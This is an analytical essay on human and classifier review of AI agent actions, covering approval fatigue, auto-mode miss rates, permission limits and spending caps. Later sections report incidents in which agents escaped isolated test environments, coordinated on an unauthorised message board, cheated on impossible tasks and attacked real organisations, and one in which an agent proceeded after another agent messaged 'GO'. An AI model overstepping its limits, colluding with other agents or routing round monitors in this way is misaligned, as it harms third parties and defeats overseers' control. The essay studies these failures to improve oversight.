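The best-known evidence that people approve requests without checking them comes from Claude Code. In its engineering post on auto mode, in which a classifier reviews actions instead of the user, Anthropic reports that users accept 93% of permission prompts. It connects this with approval fatigue, in which people stop paying attention after a long run of requests. Anthropic's August 2026 announcement puts the acceptance rate at 97%.

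Neither figure reveals how many bad actions people stop. The approval rate is

*p*(1 − *f*) + (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*)

If 98% of the agent's actions are right, a perfect reviewer approves 98% of all actions, and someone who approves everything without looking approves 100%. A 97% approval rate could therefore come from careful users who refuse every bad action and occasionally a good one.

To measure *d*, somebody has to know which actions were wrong. One method is to put known errors in an agent's output and check whether its user catches them, which *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) recommends as direct evidence of whether the user's judgement has got worse.

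### Planted commands

Anthropic tested whether people reviewing permission prompts would refuse a dangerous command. Through a research vendor, it hired 1,053 testers who knew only that they were taking part in a coding study. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which could not actually run. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session, but only about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

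The decline is consistent with approval fatigue, but fatigue within a session can't explain most of the misses, because the testers let about 83% of the dangerous commands through even early on. Perhaps they had learned to click through prompts in their ordinary work, or didn't understand the commands. They also had little to lose, because they were working in an environment the study supplied, not on their own projects. People might look harder at a command that could delete their own work, so the 13.6% catch rate may be too low for ordinary users.

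In the invented example, a reviewer with a catch rate of 13.6% prevents about 14 cents of harm per question but costs 50 cents. Asking the reviewer saves money only when a wrong action costs more than about 184 dollars. With a catch rate of 5%, the break-even point is 500 dollars.

Anthropic also ran the auto mode classifier on the same commands. It blocked 937 of the 1,053 (89.0%). Testers had approved 800 of those, and they refused only 6 that the classifier allowed. Adding human approval to the classifier would have raised the catch rate only to 89.6%.

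The testers were also less useful as a second check than you would expect from their overall catch rate. The classifier allowed 116 dangerous commands, and the testers refused 6 of them. At their overall rate, they would have refused about 16. The commands that the classifier missed seem to have been unusually hard for people to catch too.

Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI security, accepts that confirmation fatigue is real and that auto mode is better than constant approval requests. But he notes that the classifier would still have allowed 11% of the dangerous commands, and he would like more independent confirmation of Anthropic's claims. That seems reasonable, because Anthropic chose the commands, built the classifier and sells the product. Anthropic also did not report how often the testers refused safe commands, so the study measures *d* but not *f*.

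### People outside software

Anthropic's testers reviewed shell commands, which even programmers can find hard to read. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) gave plain-language requests to people who don't work in software. Each of the 113 participants supervised a simulated assistant through the same 18 actions, which included sorting an inbox and booking a ride to the airport. Seven of the actions, such as reading private messages or buying a lounge pass, went beyond what the user had asked for.

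The 34 people who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of the overreach and allowed 94.1% of the actions the task required, so in the calculation *d* was about 0.60 and *f* about 0.06. They did much better than the testers, but their conditions were easier. More than a third of the actions were overreach, so participants had good reason to be suspicious, and the assistant asked only 18 questions. Somebody who sees one bad request in fifty, as in the invented example, would probably look less carefully.

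Even a reviewer this good might not be worth consulting about small mistakes. With *p* = 0.98, *h* = 50 and *c* = 0.50, asking saves money only if a right action is worth less than about 1.70 dollars, because above that the mistaken refusals cost too much.

The catch rate also depended heavily on the action. In the group, 88% let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, but only 21% let it announce publicly that the user was travelling. The phone call counts as overreach because nobody had asked for it, although many people would welcome it. Yan's figure therefore measures how often people held the agent to its instructions, which isn't quite the same as how often they prevented harm.

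Yan also tested two ways to ask users for approval less often. In one, a model allowed eight of the actions automatically and sent the other ten, including all seven cases of overreach, to the user. In the other, participants chose "allow", "ask" or "never" in advance for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data.

| Design | Average number of requests | Overreach blocked |
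|---|---|---|
| Approval of every action | 18.0 | 59.6% |
| A model decides what to ask about | 10.0 | 53.9% |
| The user sets rules in advance | 10.9 | 39.6% |

Neither group that saw fewer requests judged them better, which suggests that fatigue was not the whole problem. Participants who set their own rules approved 66.8% of the overreach they were asked about, compared with 40.3% in the group that had to approve every action. The participants who set rules had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they still had to make most decisions themselves.

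Eighteen requests may be too few to tire anyone, so the study is weak evidence against fatigue over a working day. The groups also weren't fully comparable, because Yan recruited some extra participants only for the group with rules, and the requests that group saw depended on what its members had chosen. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that asking fewer questions will get better answers. A participant who had written the rule "ask me before spending" may have felt protected by it, and then treated the request as a sign that the system was working.

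### Confidence is a poor guide

People who miss a mistake usually don't know they missed it. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) asked 36 people to complete six small programming tasks with a coding agent while cameras and sensors recorded what they did. In two of the tasks, the agent's code passed all the automatic checks but contained a defect. Participants could find the defect only by reading the code, thinking about the requirements or writing their own tests.

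They resolved 28 of the 71 silent defects with a usable result. In 34 of the 43 failures, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. The time they spent was a better guide to whether they had resolved the defect than their confidence was. They averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they resolved the defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it.

These participants were checking finished code, which gave them much more information than a single line in a permission prompt, and they had no time limit. A user who has to approve an action in the middle of other work is in a worse position, so the study doesn't suggest that permission prompts would do better.

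A visible failure made participants more careful, but apparently not for long. They resolved 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a task in which the automatic checks had failed, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The numbers are small, and the tasks differed in difficulty, although the gap in results remained after Dissanayake and colleagues adjusted for that. If the pattern holds more widely, reviewers are more likely to miss a reliable agent's defects, because long runs of correct work make them less careful.

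Researchers found the same problem in aviation and industrial control long before language models. Dissanayake and colleagues trace it to Lisanne Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which observed that automating routine work turns people into supervisors while depriving them of the experience they need to step in. In *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"* (1993), Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh had people monitor an automated system during a simulated flight. People noticed fewer of the system's failures when its reliability was constant and high than when it varied. The problem appeared when they also had other tasks to do, as a developer approving commands usually does.

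A second line of research concerns automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice instead of looking for other evidence. In *Does automation bias decision-making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) gave some participants in a simulated flight an automated aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to mention a problem, these participants missed it more often than those without an aid. Some also followed the aid's wrong advice when their instruments contradicted it. A permission prompt makes both errors easy, because the agent has already chosen the action and the user can simply agree.

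### Automated reviewers

If people catch so few bad actions, a developer might have a model approve actions instead, as Anthropic does in Claude Code's auto mode. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), version 2.1.283 made auto mode the default on every plan.

Its classifier works in two stages. A fast filter gives a yes-or-no answer and errs towards blocking. If the filter flags an action, the same model reasons through the decision. The classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't persuade it to approve an action. It also doesn't see what the agent's tools return, which keeps out hostile instructions hidden in web pages and files.

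Anthropic's engineering post reports how both stages performed on three sets of actions:

| Test | Fast filter alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Safe actions blocked, out of 10,000 real ones | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Dangerous actions missed, out of 52 real ones | 6.6% | 17% |
| Attempts to leak data missed, out of 1,000 synthetic ones | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage makes auto mode tolerable, but it more than doubles the share of dangerous actions that get through. Anthropic accepted a lower *d* in return for a much lower *f*.

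The 17% miss rate is the most relevant of these figures because it comes from real cases in which an agent went further than its user wanted. It is also the least precise, since there were only 52 cases and the true rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%. Anthropic collected the cases from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or somebody had flagged it later, so the sample leaves out cases that nobody noticed.

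In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. For example, a user might ask the agent to "clean up" a set of proposed code changes, and the agent might overwrite the project's shared history, a related action that the user didn't authorise.

In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this weakness from outside the company. They wrote 128 requests in which the user's general aim was clear but the limits of the request were easy to get wrong. In one, the user asks the agent to cancel an old job on a shared computer cluster, where other people have jobs with very similar names.

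The agent attempted 142 unsafe actions, and auto mode allowed 115 of them, or 81.0%. Of those, 51 were edits to files inside the project, which auto mode allows without review on the grounds that users can inspect and reverse them later. When the agent couldn't find the command for deleting an item, it often edited the file that listed the items instead, with the same effect. The classifier allowed 64 of the 91 unsafe actions it checked, or 70.3%, and blocked 22 of the 69 safe ones.

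Ji and colleagues say that their figures aren't comparable with Anthropic's 17%, because they deliberately put permitted and forbidden targets close together. A user whose requests are usually clear should expect a lower miss rate, so *d* depends on the work as well as on the reviewer. Since the evaluation in April 2026, Anthropic has also given the classifier more information about the user's project. The study can't show whether human approval would have been better, because no person reviewed the same actions.

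To test auto mode against deliberate attacks, Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to hide malicious instructions in material that the agent would read. None of 720 attempts succeeded against three recent Claude models. The classifier may have contributed little to this result, because the average success rate against Anthropic's latest models was only 0.09% even with permission checks switched off. Willison doubts that any version of auto mode could stop a plausible instruction to install a software package that turns out to be malicious.

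### What the reviewer can see

Willison's example is difficult for any reviewer who has only the text of a command. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives a simpler one. A user asks an agent to remove old build files and recompile a program, and the agent proposes `make clean && make`. What `clean` does depends on a file in the project, so the same command deletes files that the computer can easily recreate in one project and the source code and its history in another.

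Careful reading of the prompt can't distinguish the two. The problem seems to be common in practice. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had switched on automatic approval. In 31, the prompt had shown a command without showing what it would do to the files. (Some reports belong to both groups.)

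Wu and colleagues built a system called Caper that runs each command in an isolated copy of the workspace before anybody approves it. Caper records which files changed, which secrets the command read and whether it tried to use the network. A model then compares these effects with the user's request. If the model rejects the effects, Caper restores the earlier state and gives the agent the reason.

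Wu and colleagues tested Caper on a benchmark in which the danger was hidden inside the tools that commands invoked. With Caper, 7.8% of tasks ended in harm, compared with at least 35.3% for six existing systems. Caper blocked 1.0% of harmless tasks that looked identical from the outside. Auto mode was one of the six systems, but the researchers ran it with an OpenAI model as its classifier, so they didn't test the reviewer that Anthropic's customers get. They also built the benchmark themselves, by extending an existing one, to test the weakness that Caper addresses.

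Caper gives its report to a model, but a person could read one too. "This will delete your source code" is much easier to judge than `make clean`. Nobody has yet shown how much such reports would raise the human catch rate, and they would not help the participants in Yan's study, who approved 40% of the overreach even though the requests described it plainly.

### Approving less and interrupting more

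The evidence so far suggests that routine approvals are close to a formality. Resilient Cyber, a security newsletter, draws this conclusion from the 93% approval rate and argues that companies should not rely on per-action approval as a main safety control. But Anthropic's February 2026 usage study, *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, suggests that people may stop reading prompts because they are finding a better way to supervise.

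Anthropic analysed millions of interactions, using its own models to classify them so that employees didn't have to read private conversations. Among Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions, about 20% of sessions ran with full automatic approval. Among those who had reached 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%. But the experienced users also interrupted the agent more. New users stopped it in about 5% of turns, and experienced users in about 9%. (A turn runs from when the agent starts working to when it stops.)

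Anthropic infers that people move from approving each action to watching the work and stepping in when something goes wrong. The longest turns nearly doubled in length, which fits this account, but they make up only about one turn in a thousand. By mid-February they had become somewhat shorter again, while the number of users had doubled since January.

A weakness of comparing new and experienced users is that people who reach 750 sessions may have been different from the start. Someone who finds prompts annoying but likes the agent may switch them off early and keep using it, while a more cautious person gives up after ten sessions. The share of automatic approval would then rise with experience even if nobody changed their habits. Anthropic also notes that people who approve each action have less need to interrupt, because they can object at the prompt. Part of the increase in interruptions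 from 5% to 9% could therefore be objections that users would otherwise have made at the prompt.

Users most often interrupted the agent to supply missing technical information or a correction (32% of interruptions). Another 17% of interruptions came when the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Other users had enough help already, wanted to do the next step themselves or had changed their minds about the task. Stopping a dangerous action isn't among the five reasons that Anthropic lists, although some cases could fall under corrections or "doing too much". The interruptions are good evidence that users pay attention to whether the work is going well, but much weaker evidence that they notice when it is becoming unsafe.

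Experience with agents may not make people better at noticing defects, either. Dissanayake and colleagues found no association between how much participants used agents and how many silent defects they resolved. Skill at the underlying work did help. Self-described beginners in Python, the language of the tasks, resolved 17% of the defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. An experienced Claude Code user who is also a good programmer may well be an effective monitor, but probably because of their programming skill.

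Supervision also seems to decrease as tasks get harder. When agents that other companies had built on Anthropic's models worked on the simplest tasks, about 87% of their actions had some human involvement, compared with 67% on complex tasks. Both figures are probably too high, because the model that classified the actions sometimes mislabeled them as having human involvement.

The agent made up for some of this by stopping to ask questions. Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and on complex tasks it stopped to ask more often than people interrupted it. The most common reason for stopping, at 35%, was to offer a choice between approaches, while only 11% of stops were to get approval before acting. Anthropic cautions that the agent may not be asking at the right moments.

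Among sessions flagged by Anthropic's safety systems, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. This difference is hard to interpret because users chose their own mode, and Anthropic advises them to manually review actions that change important live systems. If they follow this advice, manual sessions will include more of the work in which a mistake is serious, and could have a higher rate of harm even if approval helps prevent it.

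Many approvals of routine commands are a formality, and users who stop giving them probably lose little protection. Some of these users still watch the agent work and can correct it if it misunderstands the job or pursues a bad plan. But watching can't replace approval for an action that takes effect in a second and can't be undone, such as emailing a customer list to a stranger.

### Saving approval for the actions that need it

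Such actions are rare. Anthropic estimated that 0.8% of the actions it sampled from other companies' agents were irreversible. At that rate, an agent that took 1,000 actions and asked only about the irreversible ones would ask for approval about eight times. The harm from a mistake would be high each time, and the reviewer could give each request more attention, so both *h* and *d* would favour asking.

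*A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (Huang and Zhou, 2026) describes a way to decide which actions need human approval. The system sorts actions by whether anyone can undo them and how much damage they could do. It first blocks anything on a list of forbidden actions, then allows anything on a list of safe ones, and sends only the rest to a person. This is a design rather than an empirical finding, and it moves some of the difficulty from the reviewer to whoever writes the lists. If an irreversible action ends up on the safe list, nobody will review it before it runs.

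Some companies already use more than a yes-or-no prompt. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes three kinds of control in OpenAI's web-browsing agent, Operator. Operator asked for confirmation before actions with real consequences, required the user to watch while it worked on sensitive sites such as email, and refused some high-risk tasks. The document also mentions Google DeepMind research that anticipates attacks designed to tire reviewers out or to show them a harmless-looking summary of a harmful action. Fixed lists of actions to approve or refuse automatically give some protection against attempts to tire reviewers out, because an attacker can't use those actions to flood them with requests.

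Organisations can also change who reviews an agent's work and for how long. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* suggests dividing long periods of oversight between several people, choosing reviewers with the expertise to judge the work, and excluding anyone who benefits from an approval. For the refund agent, that would rule out a clerk whose bonus depends on how many claims the shop closes in a day. The owner could then test whether the changes had worked by planting errors, such as a refund claim for a coat that the shop never sold. If the reviewer approved it, that would be better evidence about the quality of review than a month of approval rates.

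A company may decide that approval given during a task is not enough to allow the most harmful actions. Anthropic designed auto mode never to approve sending code or secrets to an outside destination, even if the user asks. A user who wants to do this has to switch to another mode or run the command themselves.

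## What keeps an agent within its limits

Auto mode's ban on sending secrets to an outside destination is an operating limit rather than a question for a reviewer. A limit can apply to the five-hundredth action just as it did to the first, which is its main advantage over a human reviewer who gets tired. But each kind of limit covers only some of the harm an agent can do, and some limits are only written in the agent's instructions.

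An agent with bounded autonomy usually has several limits at once. Shajari treats permissions, resources, delegation, approvals and environments as separate dimensions of an agent's authority, because one change can tighten some of them and loosen others. The online shop's refund agent could have seven kinds of limit:

| Limit | Setting for the refund agent | What it prevents | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
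| Tools and data | It can look up orders and pay refunds, but can't change prices | Whole classes of action | Misuse of the tools it has |
| Sums and rates | 200 dollars per refund, 50 refunds a day | Large or rapid losses of money | Harm that costs no money |
| Time | Its access expires every evening | Activity while nobody is watching | Damage that takes seconds |
| Reversibility | Refunds stay pending overnight | Permanent effects of mistakes that someone finds in time | Mistakes that nobody looks for |
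| Delegation | Any sub-agents share its limits | Multiplication of its authority | Agents that cooperate without formal delegation |
| Escalation | It stops if the order and the customer's message disagree | Guesses in cases it recognises as difficult | Confident mistakes |
| Off-switch | The owner can halt it and cut its access | Further harm | Harm it has already done |

Removing a tool is the bluntest of these. The refund agent needs its order-lookup tool, so the shop can't remove it, but it can restrict what the tool accepts. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* calls this "tool fencing" and distinguishes between restricting the targets a tool can reach, for example to the order named in the customer's message, and restricting the values it accepts, for example to a refund no larger than the price paid. Restricting targets would prevent the agent from copying the whole customer list, but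 the agent could still put one customer's address in a reply to another.

### The arithmetic of a spending cap

The refund agent's cap of 10,000 dollars a day holds only if the shop keeps a single count of its refunds.

Suppose the agent hands its work to three sub-agents to clear a backlog, and each has its own counter. The maximum is now 3 × 50 × 200 = 30,000 dollars a day, even though every sub-agent stays within its limit. If each of the three can start three more, there are twelve counters and the maximum is 120,000 dollars a day.

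The shop can fix this by having the payment provider keep a single counter for all the sub-agents. The provider must check the counter and add to it in one step. Otherwise, three sub-agents could read "49" at the same moment and each send what should be the fiftieth refund, for a total of 52 refunds and $10,400.

A daily cap also depends on when the day begins. If the counter resets at midnight, the agent can send 50 refunds just before and 50 just after, paying out 20,000 dollars in a few minutes. A cap on any rolling 24-hour period prevents that.

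It isn't always obvious which of two sets of limits is stricter. If the owner changes the limits to 20 refunds a day of up to 300 dollars each, the daily maximum falls to 6,000 dollars, but the agent can now make a single 300-dollar payment, which the old limits ruled out. Shajari counts one set of limits as contained in another only if it is no more permissive in any respect. By that definition, neither set contains the other, and an owner who calls the change "tightening" is only partly right.

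The cap keeps a faulty agent from paying out more than 10,000 dollars a day, but the agent can still cause harm worth more than that. It can email one customer's address and order history to another, or wrongly reject valid claims, and neither counts toward the cap.

### How permitted steps add up to a forbidden result

Most limits apply to one action at a time, so an agent can reach a forbidden result through a series of permitted steps. Suppose a shop's agent needs a clerk's approval for any refund above 200 dollars. The agent could still settle a 600-dollar claim without approval by issuing three refunds of 200 dollars. The shop can prevent this by applying the limit to the total refunded on each order instead of to each payment.

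Combinations that involve data are harder to control. The agent needs to read Anna's order when she complains and email Ben when he complains. If it reads Anna's order and then emails the contents to Ben, it has leaked her data using only permitted steps. To prevent this, the system around the agent has to record what the agent has read and use that record to decide what it can send. For example, after opening Anna's order, the agent might be able to email only Anna until it starts a new session. This rule would also block some useful messages, such as one telling Ben that Anna has returned the coat he bought for her.

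Listing every forbidden sequence of actions isn't practical, because even ten permitted actions allow 100,000 (10⁵) possible sequences of five. It is usually easier to limit the result, for example by capping the total paid on an order.

Several agents can also combine their permissions. Suppose one agent can read customer records but not send email, and another can send email but not read the records. Each looks safe alone, but if they share a folder, the first can leave customer data there for the second to send. In its technical report on a security incident in July 2026, OpenAI warns that agents can combine weaknesses, credentials and permissions into routes that people miss when they assess each one separately.

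### Undoing an action

Approval doesn't make an action easier to undo, so a developer who wants mistakes to be reversible has to change the action itself. Safin and Balta describe one method, "write staging", in which the agent creates a draft or pending record and a separate step makes it official. The refund agent could create pending refunds that the payment provider pays the next morning. Until then, the clerk can cancel them. The payment can't be reversed once it is made, so the delay is useful only if somebody checks the list before then.

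An action can also be reversible in one respect but not in another. One of their examples is an agent in a public office that sorts incoming documents and emails each one to the responsible department. They classed the email as reversible and did not add a draft stage, partly because the people receiving the documents could correct mistakes. That seems reasonable for a building application, which the wrong department can forward. But if the document contains a person's medical history, the wrong department may already have read it, and forwarding it won't undo that.

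### Asking for help and switching off

The same office also used escalation. At first, an expert had to confirm every document before the agent sent it. As the document classifier became more accurate, the developers had the agent consult the expert only when the classifier's confidence fell below a threshold.

This saves time, but the expert sees only the mistakes that the classifier makes with low confidence. Suppose the classifier gets 20 documents in 1,000 wrong, 15 of them with high confidence. The expert will see only the other five. A higher confidence threshold would catch more mistakes, but the expert would also have to check more documents that were classified correctly.

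Software can enforce an escalation rule without relying on the agent's judgement. The shop's payment tool can block any refund above 200 dollars and put the claim in the clerk's queue, even if the agent has noticed nothing unusual. Such rules work for conditions that a program can test, but the agent still has to recognise unusual cases that no rule covers.

The off-switch is for cases where the other limits have failed. Ghanem argues that people should keep the authority to halt a system even where machines do most of the checking, because a single fault might compromise every check inside the system. Someone has to notice the problem and be willing to use the switch. The switch also has to do more than stop the agent's program. If the refund agent has already scheduled 30 payments with the provider, they will still go out after the agent stops unless the owner cancels them or cuts off the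 agent's access.

### Instructions and enforcement

A developer can write a limit such as "never refund more than 200 dollars" in an agent's prompt or build it into the payment tool as a check. The instruction in the prompt works only if the model follows it, while the check rejects any larger refund the model attempts, even if a dishonest customer has misled the model.

Instructions are still necessary, because no program can check a rule such as "be reasonable about late returns". Shajari warns that writing a requirement into a formal policy doesn't guarantee that it will be met if nobody can reliably observe or enforce it, and says this applies to many social and ethical requirements. Companies have long had the same problem with human staff, but an employee who has the password and formal permission to do something harmful may hold back because of professional judgement or the risk of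 losing their job. Shajari points out that agents don't face those penalties and that companies can't assume they have the judgement. Companies therefore have reason to enforce some rules for agents that they would leave to an employee's discretion.

A classifier that reviews an agent's actions is somewhere between an instruction and a hard limit. It runs outside the agent, so the agent can't simply ignore it, but it can misjudge an action, as Claude Code's classifier sometimes did in Anthropic's tests. A tool that compares a payment amount with 200 should never make that kind of mistake, but it can't judge whether a user consented to something.

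Coding agents need two separate decisions about limits. The approval policy determines which actions need review. In Claude Code, the user can approve actions, leave them to the classifier or switch the checks off. Isolation determines what the actions can reach, and the user can change it by running the agent somewhere else. Shapira and colleagues, for example, sometimes ran Claude Code or Cursor, another coding agent, directly on the virtual machines of the agents they were testing. The two choices give four combinations:

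| | Isolated environment | Computer with real files and accounts |
|---|---|---|
| The agent asks first | Little can go wrong, but the user spends time on harmless requests | A careless approval can do real damage |
| The agent acts without asking | Mistakes stay inside if the isolation works | Mistakes take effect immediately |

Switching off approvals is much riskier on a work laptop than in a sealed test environment, even when the user changes the same setting. Autonomy levels based on user involvement don't capture this difference, because they distinguish the rows of this table but not the columns.

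### Missing limits

*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira and colleagues, February 2026) describes agents that were isolated on their own virtual machines but had few other limits. The agents could edit their own operating instructions, so even the limits written there were not fixed.

Isolation protected the researchers' computers, but it couldn't protect the agents' mailboxes, because handling email was part of the agents' job. The agents carried out most requests from people who weren't their owners, as long as the requests weren't obviously harmful. One agent gave a researcher who wasn't its owner a list of 124 emails, then the contents of nine that had nothing to do with that researcher. Another refused a direct request for a social security number the researchers had invented, but later released it in a larger reply.

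A simple cap on messages or running time could have stopped the loops in which agents wasted computing resources. Protecting the emails would have been harder, because the system would have had to verify who was asking, and the researchers found that people could impersonate an agent's owner.

The agents did keep to some boundaries without enforcement. For example, one refused to help fake the sender of an email. Shapira and colleagues were looking for vulnerabilities, and one example is enough to show that a vulnerability exists. They did not try to estimate how often the agents failed.

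### Limits that agents overstepped

OpenAI had much stronger limits in place in July 2026, when it tested how well its models could attack software. In the test, ExploitGym, an agent must exploit a flaw in a program and retrieve a hidden piece of data. OpenAI ran the agents in isolated environments and intended to keep them off the internet and apart from one another. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents got around both restrictions and then broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

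Two employees of METR, which evaluates AI models, and a researcher from Redwood Research investigated the attack. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack.

Many of these agents had recognised in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their assigned task. OpenAI describes one agent that paused over an unauthorised step, then went ahead after another agent, which had no authority to permit it, sent the message "GO". Other agents refused to take part, so the instructed limit had some effect, but not enough to stop the group.

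The test itself gave agents a reason to keep looking for other routes. None of OpenAI's models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and METR found that the agents that began looking for ways to cheat were usually ones with impossible tasks. The 198 unsolved tasks made up 93% of those that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up as one that a model had solved before:

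(0.93 ÷ 198) ÷ (0.07 ÷ 700) ≈ 47

OpenAI also found that the longer agents worked, the more likely they were to probe their environment. This suggests that a time limit, or an accepted way to report that a task is impossible, might have prevented some of the trouble. OpenAI says it now rewards models in training for identifying broken tasks, asking for clarification or stopping safely.

Only some of this was a failure of strong limits. In May, during earlier training, agents had exchanged messages without breaking into anything. OpenAI had given each of them access to the same internal service for another purpose, and they used it to leave notes for one another, which defeated the plan to keep them separate. Agents exploited previously unknown flaws to get past the network controls only later.

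The number of agents matters too. METR reports that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of them. If each agent had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding a gap, and the chances were independent, the probability that at least one of 20,000 agents would find it is

1 − (1 − 1/10,000)²⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 86%

The 1 in 10,000 figure is invented, but it illustrates why a limit that almost always holds for one agent may not hold for a large group. If the agents can communicate, only one of them has to find a way past the limit. OpenAI concludes that nobody should assume any single control is fully robust, and that each security aim needs several independent controls.

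People also had chances to stop the agents sooner. An internal team noticed some of the messages and unauthorised internet access in late May. On 27 June, a security alert led responders to an ExploitGym evaluation, but the on-call staff advised that stopping it wasn't necessary. OpenAI took the affected service offline on 5 July after agents overloaded it, and restarted the cybersecurity tests two days later. The attack on Hugging Face began that week. When OpenAI stopped the evaluation after a new alert on 19 July, it had to remove 22 administrator accounts that models had created.

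In June, the run continued despite unresolved doubt. OpenAI has since changed its default response, and for the most severe alerts, responders should now pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

OpenAI says its current system for monitoring agents' reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. That is plausible, but OpenAI had improved the monitor using what it learned from the incident, so this was an easier test than the original one. METR's team spent only six days at OpenAI and had about 1,300 very long transcripts, so it relied heavily on AI agents for the analysis. METR warns that these agents are often unreliable, so its totals are probably better treated as estimates than exact counts.

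### Limits that people configured badly

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to check its own cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 runs. The review found three incidents, across six runs, in which a model gained unauthorised access to a real organisation's systems.

The models had internet access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and an outside company that ran the tests, so they had not broken out of a sealed environment. The prompt had told them that they were in a simulation without internet access. Anthropic had described a limit that nobody was enforcing. This may have been worse than describing none, because the models treated real computers as part of the exercise.

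One limit in the tests was badly configured, and the prompt didn't limit where the models could look for the hidden data. Anthropic thinks clearly listing the systems in scope would probably have prevented the problem.

The three models responded differently to evidence that their targets were real:

- Claude Opus 4.7 recognised in all four of its runs that it had reached a real system, but continued the attack.
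- Claude Mythos 5 considered whether it was on the real internet, then wrongly concluded that it was still in a simulation.
- An internal research model concluded that its target was real and stopped, although Anthropic thinks it should have stopped sooner.

Anthropic considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' alignment. The open connection supports this view, but Opus 4.7's behaviour doesn't fit it very well. Anthropic says the model continued because it assumed the real system was part of the challenge, but that reasoning appears in the company's detailed account of only two of the four runs. Anthropic also cautions that three separate incidents aren't a controlled comparison, so the newest model's better response is only weak evidence of progress.

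The Mythos 5 incident shows that undoing an action an hour later can do little good. The model published a malicious software package on a public site, and the site's security systems automatically removed it about an hour later. By then, 15 real computers had downloaded and run the package, and removing it from the site did nothing for them.

Nobody noticed the incidents for some time. The earliest happened in April, Anthropic began its review on 23 July, and the two affected organisations it managed to reach hadn't detected the activity themselves. A network alert when an agent first connected to the internet would have revealed the mistake without anyone having to judge the agent's intentions.

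### Open access and an unenforced scope

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) had a similar incident in late July. It ran a cybersecurity evaluation 122 times with several models. In 10 of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations on the internet.

Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reports that this time AISI had intentionally switched on internet access and disabled the developers' cybersecurity filters. The agents went beyond the intended scope of the test, for example by sending malicious files to real people, but they didn't break out of their isolated environments. Mythos 5 took 17 of the out-of-scope actions, and a single run of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

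The isolation worked as AISI had set it up, but it didn't restrict whom the agents could contact. A list of permitted addresses might have done so, though it would have made the test less realistic. AISI contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it. But the technical paper that Willison (2026) quotes dates the activity from 25 to 28 July, so the agents had up to three days to act. According to the paper, the agents' attempts failed and AISI knows of no resulting harm.

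Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of a newer model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. A scope can be set by instructions, technical restrictions or both, and it is unclear from this description which kind of limit failed. Withholding the model keeps it from the public, but OpenAI still needs reliable limits for any internal use.

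### Why these numbers aren't failure rates

Anthropic found unauthorised access in 6 of 141,006 runs, or about 1 in 23,500, while AISI found unauthorised actions in 10 of 122, or about 1 in 12. The second rate is nearly 2,000 times the first, although Mythos 5 appears in both sets of runs. Differences between the tests probably explain most of this gap. Anthropic's total covers a wide range of evaluations, many of them in environments that were supposed to have no internet connection, whereas AISI ran a much smaller set of tests with the connection deliberately open.

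Neither rate applies to an agent that answers customers' emails, because all these cybersecurity tests asked agents to attack something, and the developers or testers had switched off safeguards to measure what the models could do. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI measured how often a model tried to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym. That rate could fall by a factor of more than 100 when OpenAI used ChatGPT's ordinary instructions and surrounding software. Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing* reports that neither model in AISI's incident was commercially available in the configuration AISI tested.

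A low rate in ordinary use could still mean many incidents, because people run far more agents at work than in tests. If agents went beyond their limits in one session in 100,000, a service with a million sessions a day would have about ten incidents daily. Agents in ordinary use also have access to real accounts from the start, so they can do harm without escaping from anything.

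## Assigning and checking a level

In its cybersecurity tests, Anthropic described a limit that nobody had checked, and an autonomy level can be wrong in the same way. A vendor may sell an agent as Feng L4 because its designers intended it to ask before consequential actions, even though it asks only some of the time. A buyer who relies on the label needs to know who assigned it and on what evidence.

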